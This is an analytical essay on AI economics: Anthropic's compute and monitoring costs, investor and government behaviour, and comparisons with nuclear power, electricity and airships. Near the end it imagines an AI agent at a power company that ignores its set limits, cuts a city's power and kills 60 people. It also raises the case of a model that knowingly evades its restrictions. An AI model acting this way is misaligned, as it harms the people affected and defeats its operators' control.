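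Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or 55% of its revenue, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). If all of that had cost 20% more, the share would have been 66%, and the operating loss would have grown from $693 million to about $2.5 billion, which Anthropic could have afforded. This increase is an upper limit on the cost of monitoring, because no company needs to monitor everything it runs.

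The full cost would also include security staff, outside testing and delay. Anthropic disclosed in the same filing that it had put off training a powerful new model because of security concerns. Delay is expensive when a company has already committed to paying for computers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic will owe SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity it has rented is ready. It would owe the same during a pause, much as a utility pays interest on an idle reactor, although it could use some of the computers to serve customers.

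Companies may also describe these costs differently to different audiences. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic plays down in its filing both the dangers of AI and how much it would pay to reduce them. A company selling shares has an obvious reason to do this. But outside shareholders will have little power to vote against safety spending. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' company holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake can choose a majority of the board. Unhappy shareholders can still sell, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money.

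### Could investors withdraw?

The four largest spenders on AI now invest almost all the cash their operations generate. They invested $496.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and took in $498 billion from operations, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). A year earlier they had $144.3 billion left over. Alphabet and Meta have stopped buying back their own shares, on which they spent more than $66 billion in the same months of 2025.

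Further growth will therefore require companies to borrow more or issue new shares, and investors have become less willing to fund them. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) describes a worldwide fall in technology shares as investors began to doubt that data centres would pay off quickly. In October Alphabet reported that its investment had exceeded the cash from its operations for a second quarter in a row, and its shares fell about 11% in after-hours trading, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026).

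OpenAI is more exposed. In September it wanted to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but it has since cut its targets to $20 billion and $1.25 trillion, as TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (2026) reports. It also postponed its stock-market listing to 2027. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, cited AI safety, but some observers suspect he feared a low price. CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026) adds that the $122 billion OpenAI raised in March could run out by 2028.

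Anthropic is the best evidence that revenue can catch up with costs. Its revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, while its computing costs fell from 201% of revenue to 55%. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic brought in $3.9 billion more cash than it used in those six months. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* that Anthropic raised more than $100 billion in November by selling shares to the public, so investors had not turned against AI as a whole. Google's cloud business also doubled its revenue in a year and tripled its operating profit.

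Falling prices don't have to reduce revenue, because customers keep moving to better models. *The Price of Intelligence* finds that the average listed price rose by about 7% a year while the price of a given level of quality fell. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that token use will grow 24-fold by 2030. If the average price per token stayed the same, revenue would also grow 24-fold. If customers stayed at the same level of quality and its price fell by 40% a year for four years, revenue would only triple. OpenAI's forecast of nearly tenfold growth lies between the two, so it depends on customers continuing to pay for improvements.

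Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $807 billion on computing over about a decade, although some of the agreements are conditional. The full amount averages about $81 billion a year. To keep computing at 55% of revenue, Anthropic would need average revenue of nearly $150 billion a year, about four and a half times its rate in the first half of 2026. Five customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of the year, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), and losing one or two would hurt revenue.

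A loss of confidence would probably slow OpenAI before it slowed the industry. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta could stop increasing their investment and still spend about $700 billion a year from their other businesses. The best models would then improve more slowly, because each has needed more computing than the last. Developers would still have their existing models to sell, and a surplus of chips might make those models cheaper to run. By contrast, utilities that cancelled reactors in the 1970s got no electricity from them.

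### Would governments step in?

Governments or armed forces might become buyers of last resort if private investors withdrew, but this is conjecture. The US Navy kept buying reactors after utilities stopped, and in August 2025 the American government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in the struggling chip maker Intel, partly for national security. Governments may also be able to afford it. The Pentagon requested $46 billion for its own AI computing, which is more than the cash OpenAI expects to use up in 2027, though Congress has not approved the request.

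American officials have so far rejected the idea of bailing out AI developers. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might guarantee loans for AI infrastructure. She withdrew the remark within a day, and David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said there would be no federal bailout, arguing that if one developer failed, others would take its place. That argument would be weaker if investors abandoned several developers at once, or if the armed forces had come to depend on the one in trouble. If the government did intervene, it might pay for secure data centres and military models but not consumer chatbots.

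## Does the history of nuclear power and other technologies apply to AI?

People often cite the same history to support very different predictions about AI. Some believe accidents stalled nuclear reactors and expect one bad accident to stall AI too. Others expect AI to spread for decades, as electricity did, or to end up inside a government weapons programme. Critics reply that nuclear comparisons are misleading because AI is software, which private companies develop and almost anyone can copy.

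### A long slowdown after an accident

*The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment*, an essay published by Just Security and the Washington think tank CNAS (2025), makes the fullest case that an accident could slow AI development. It argues that a single disaster in cybersecurity, infrastructure or biotechnology could destroy public trust, lead to harsh rules and let China overtake the United States.

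One company's accident can also hurt its competitors. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* describes AI companies as hostages of one another and notes that American support for nuclear power fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979, after an accident at one station. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, prefers the example of the *Hindenburg* disaster. Futurism's *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event* quotes him as saying that airships were "a dead technology from that point on".

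Nuclear power and airships are weaker examples of accidents setting back a technology than they seem, because customers had already begun to abandon the technology or could easily replace it. The Just Security essay cites an analysis that links Three Mile Island to a 72% fall in reactor construction worldwide, but Csereklyei found a lasting effect only in the United States, where orders had collapsed years earlier. Airships were already losing to aeroplanes. Demand for AI is still growing fast, so an accident would probably do less harm to the industry now than after investors had lost confidence.

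Geoffrey Hinton also expects a Chernobyl-like event, but he hopes it will make governments act. According to Khaama Press' *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of Major AI Crisis by 2027*, he means an attack on the power supply or a week-long disruption of the financial system. He wants a regulator like the FDA to test advanced models before release. UNIAN's *На нас чекає свій Чорнобиль*, a Ukrainian news report, says that Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing for a first disaster and strict limits after it.

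### Gradual spread, like electricity

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks that countries gain most from a general-purpose technology by spreading it through the whole economy, a process called diffusion. In an interview reproduced in *China vs. USA* (2026), he calls the contest between China and the United States a "diffusion marathon" that will last decades.

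In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) use the history of electricity to consider how AI might affect armed forces. Engineers introduced the first industrial dynamo in the 1870s, but electricity did not have its full effect on factory productivity until the 1920s. Replacing a steam engine with one electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory. Armed forces were also slow to adopt electrical technology. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to adopt it fully, partly because captains feared losing their authority at sea.

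Ding and Dafoe also argue that an army can't get far ahead of its country's civilian industry in such a technology. Before the First World War, the Russian military paid for electrical research, trained scientists and bought more electricity than any other customer. Yet at the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones, and the Germans could follow Russian orders. General backwardness doesn't explain the whole gap between Russia and Britain in electrical equipment, because Russia came much closer to Britain in submarines, which needed a smaller group of specialists. But this comparison covers only two countries, and Russia's submarines also suffered when the war cut off the supply of German engines.

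If AI follows electricity's timetable, its largest military effects may not come until around the 2050s. Ding and Dafoe accept that adoption may be faster now. One good reason to expect this is that AI can write some of the software companies need to use it, whereas electric motors couldn't redesign factories. The Pentagon's quick purchase of chatbots is weaker evidence of faster adoption, because Ding and Dafoe don't count buying a dynamo as electrification.

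On this view, the pace of technological change depends on training and reorganisation, and the armed forces are one customer among many. The direction of that change is less certain. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Ding discussed how the United States should avoid getting locked into one technological path.

### A government programme

A government that believes AI could decide a war may not want to leave it to companies. In 2024 an American government commission recommended an AI effort like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs (Hatz, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, 2025). *Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) describes a balance in which rival countries could each sabotage the other's AI infrastructure, which would deter both from trying to dominate.

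Most of the researchers Hatz reviews reject "arms race" as a description of AI competition as a whole, because AI has so many civilian uses. Defence budgets are also too small to draw the industry into military work through purchases. But a government can take control without being a large customer. The Pentagon has already barred its contractors from using Claude in military work, and officials threatened to use emergency powers against Anthropic. The case for a future government programme rests more on this kind of authority than on defence spending.

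Slow Boring's *The tragedy of the Manhattan Project* argues that the bomb programme sped up nuclear science but probably held back nuclear electricity, which gives an idea of what civilians might lose. Without the war, reactors would have come later, and regulators might have set one safety standard for reactors and coal stations, which would have made coal more expensive. Instead, Congress gave nuclear technology its own agency, which had military habits. Surveys find more support for nuclear power when the question mentions generating electricity, perhaps because people otherwise think of bombs.

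The essay presents this as speculation, and France built a large civilian nuclear industry after a similar military start. The essay's point about institutions is still useful for AI. An agency that begins by keeping models secret from foreign armies may later regulate civilian products in the same way.

### Why software may be different

Hatz identifies several critics of the nuclear comparison. Kevin Klyman and Raphael Piliero stress that AI has uses throughout the economy and that companies do much of the research. Divyansh Kaushik also objects to treating a general-purpose technology like a weapon. Ian Stewart argues that AI is hard to detect because it is digital, whereas inspectors can count nuclear material.

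*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with nuclear power stations instead of bombs. Reactors and advanced AI are both useful products that could cause more damage than their owners could pay for. This comparison avoids the objection that governments tightly control nuclear weapons, but not the objection that AI, unlike a reactor, can be downloaded and copied.

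Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, argues that AI resembles nuclear technology in the irreversible harm it could do, but has much lower barriers to entry and spreads much faster. Both differences apply to models whose developers have released their weights, the numbers a model learns in training. They apply less to the next frontier model, which needs thousands of scarce chips and a great deal of electricity.

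The critics may also simplify nuclear history. The historian Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, points out that countries have always argued over where peaceful nuclear work ends and weapons work begins. After 1945 they took more than a decade to set up an international nuclear authority, and they adopted the rules they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones. She concludes that history offers lessons but not a plan to follow.

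### What researchers have taken from nuclear history

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, then followed up their references. Each work had to focus on AI risk or governance, engage with a nuclear case or theory, and make recommendations. She left out proposals to extend existing treaties to particular military uses of AI.

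The works fall into four problem areas: the early development of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Only the last draws mainly on civilian nuclear power. Hatz cites seven works there, on subjects such as regulators, liability and incident reports. She describes none on why reactors became so expensive or why utilities stopped ordering them. The literature therefore covers how governments might control AI much more than how fast civilians will get it.

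She replies to the critics that we can also learn from the differences between technologies. For example, International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors monitor physical material. Researchers saw that this wouldn't work for software, so they turned to controlling AI chips instead. We can also learn from failures. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union rejected it, apparently because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve the American lead. Other countries would probably reject an AI agreement that protects one country's lead.

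Hatz is right that these uses don't require AI to be much like a bomb. But a comparison can only predict a slowdown if the causes are similar, so one that suggests a good policy may still be useless for prediction. Her selection rules may also make the comparison look more useful than it is, because they exclude anyone who studied nuclear history and had nothing to recommend.

### Eight conditions

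Comparing AI with reactors, aircraft and integrated circuits one condition at a time is more useful for predicting how fast AI will develop and in what direction. Which of them matches AI best is partly a matter of judgement.

| Condition | Closest match | Likely effect on pace | Likely effect on direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence share of demand | Integrated circuits since the late 1970s | Defence cuts would hardly slow AI | Civilian customers decide most features |
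| Number of developers | Aircraft, with some shared flaws as in reactors | Others continue if one stops | Customers can move to a safer supplier |
| Visibility of facilities | Reactors during training, circuits after release | Governments can stop large training runs but can't recall copies | Strict limits would favour small models |
| Time to alter a design | Integrated circuits, or faster | Shorter stoppages | Many small changes to the same design |
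| Available substitutes | Aircraft | Retreat is easier now than it will be later | People keep control of the riskiest tasks |
| Opponents who profit from a ban | Aircraft | Little lasting pressure for a complete ban | Limits in particular occupations |
| Rivalry between states | Aircraft and circuits in the Cold War | Governments avoid long halts | More secrecy and national suppliers |
| Dread | Reactors | A strong reaction to the first grave accident | More spending on visible safeguards |

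The defence share of sales is the clearest of these. Chatham House puts Pentagon contracts with large technology companies at about $53 billion between 2018 and 2022, or roughly $11 billion a year. That annual figure is about 1% of the combined 2022 sales of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, which were more than $1 trillion.

Whether an accident at one AI developer hurts the others depends less on how many developers there are than on whether customers think the same fault exists elsewhere. Four companies sold reactors to American utilities, more than now make large airliners, but an accident in one company's reactor hurt all four companies. Nearly all large language models share a basic design and similar training, so switching suppliers might not help much.

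Large data centres are easy to find because they need so much land and power, and governments and local opponents can act against them. Smaller ones are harder to detect than nuclear material, since chips aren't radioactive. A finished model is much easier to hide than a data centre. If a government limited only the largest training runs, developers would have a reason to get more out of smaller ones, as Chinese companies did under export controls.

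Developers can change an AI model within days, but proving that the change works may take much longer. The Boeing 737 MAX, for example, was grounded for well over a year, although the main repair was to software. AI developers often can't explain why a model behaved as it did, so a quick repair could fail, as the first changes to the Comet airliner did.

Most companies can still use human workers instead of AI. Most American firms were not yet using AI in early 2026, so they could easily avoid it after an accident. Fewer will be able to do so once they have reorganised their work around it. If Ding is right that technologies take decades to spread, AI will remain vulnerable to being abandoned for longer than its rapid technical progress suggests.

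Coal and gas companies gained directly when utilities stopped building reactors, but no industry of similar wealth would gain from a ban on AI. Workers have jobs to protect, but they often ask for limits on AI rather than a ban. Hollywood writers went on strike for nearly five months in 2023 and won rules that limit how studios can use AI in scripts without banning it. AI companies may also lobby for rules that hurt their competitors more than themselves.

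Rivalry between states makes a long halt less likely but doesn't rule one out. The United States let civilian reactor orders collapse in the middle of the Cold War, while the Soviet Union kept building. The United States could do this because its Navy had its own reactors. But the American armed forces use much the same AI models as civilians, so a halt to AI would affect both.

Rivalry can also make safety work less effective. Hatz describes a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in which safety research can raise the overall risk by encouraging competitors to release immature systems sooner. In a study of nuclear safety, Ding found that countries need more trust to share complex safety technology, because explaining it can reveal secrets. Countries should therefore find it easier to share simple AI safety methods than those that require access to a rival's models.

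AI is most like nuclear reactors in the dread it inspires. Like radiation, it is hard to understand and could harm many people at once. *The China Syndrome*, a frightening film about a near-meltdown, opened twelve days before the Three Mile Island accident, so Americans had it in mind when the accident happened. Films have also shown murderous computers for more than half a century. But many people use AI every day by choice, which should make it seem less strange.

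Fatal accidents with more specialised machines have not stopped AI development. Cuthbertson's *It's going to take a catastrophic event* mentions a robot that crushed a worker at a Volkswagen factory in Germany and a growing number of deaths involving self-driving cars. The AI Incident Database recorded 253 incidents of all kinds in 2024, a record at the time. But the public could treat deaths involving robots and self-driving cars as factory or road accidents, and might react differently if a general-purpose model that they also use at home caused a death.

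AI is now in strong demand and its faults are usually cheap to repair, neither of which was true of American reactors. Public dread alone is therefore unlikely to cause the kind of collapse that nuclear power suffered in the United States, but it could still cause a severe backlash if a fault appeared that nobody knew how to repair.

### A fatal accident

Suppose an AI agent at an electricity company cuts off a city's power on a freezing night and 60 people die. Investigators find that the agent ignored limits the company had set, and trace the fault to one developer's model.

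The families would sue regardless. The developer might argue that its tests were normal for the industry, but that might not protect it. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case in which a tugboat owner was liable for lost cargo because the boat had no working radio receiver, although most tugs had none. The court compared the price of a radio with the value of the cargo. An AI developer could lose in the same way if a cheap test would have found the fault. The electricity company might share the blame because it gave the agent control of the grid.

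Just Security warns that regulators could halt all similar models, customers could cancel contracts and investors could withdraw. The halt may do less damage than the rules that follow. Suppose five developers each produce one new model a year, or 50 in total over a decade. A six-month halt would reduce that total by half a model if only the developer responsible stopped, or by two and a half if all five did. If new rules permanently lengthened development from 12 months to 18, the total would fall to about 33. Developers might then put more effort into narrow tools that are easier to approve.

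Countries would probably respond differently from one another, as they did to nuclear reactors. According to AI Impacts, France embraced nuclear power, rules in the United States made new stations too expensive, Germany closed its stations, and Italy has rejected them for decades. A country that stopped developing AI could still use foreign models over the internet, unless it banned those too.

If AI instead develops like electricity, the developer loses customers and power companies adopt new standards, but most uses of AI continue. Early electricity also killed people. In October 1889, a crowd watched a telegraph lineman, John Feeks, die in a tangle of wires above a Manhattan street. The city cut down many overhead wires and companies moved their cables underground, but electrification continued. The equivalent for AI might be a rule that no agent can cut off a city's power without a person's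 approval. This would slow the use of AI in power grids for a few years and have little effect on its use in office software.

If rivalry between states were strong, the government might take over the investigation and classify its findings. It could keep the most capable models for its own use and let developers continue in secure facilities, so military work would go on while civilian releases slowed. Other developers might never learn the cause, much as the operators at Chernobyl didn't learn what had happened at Leningrad. If rival countries expect to sabotage each other's AI, officials might also mistake the blackout for an attack at first, which would risk escalation.

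If the critics of nuclear comparisons are right, closing the developer's data centres would not remove the danger. If the developer had released the model's weights and thousands of organisations had copies, regulators couldn't find every copy, so they would have to control what power companies and hospitals connect to AI. Development would continue in other countries and with smaller models, possibly under less supervision.

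The cause of the accident could matter more than the number of deaths. If someone had given the agent the wrong permissions, other companies could check their own systems within days. If the model had understood its restrictions and deliberately evaded them, every developer that used similar training would have to show that its models wouldn't do the same, and nobody yet has a reliable way to do that. AI would then resemble gene therapy in 1999, when the danger was known but no safer method was ready.
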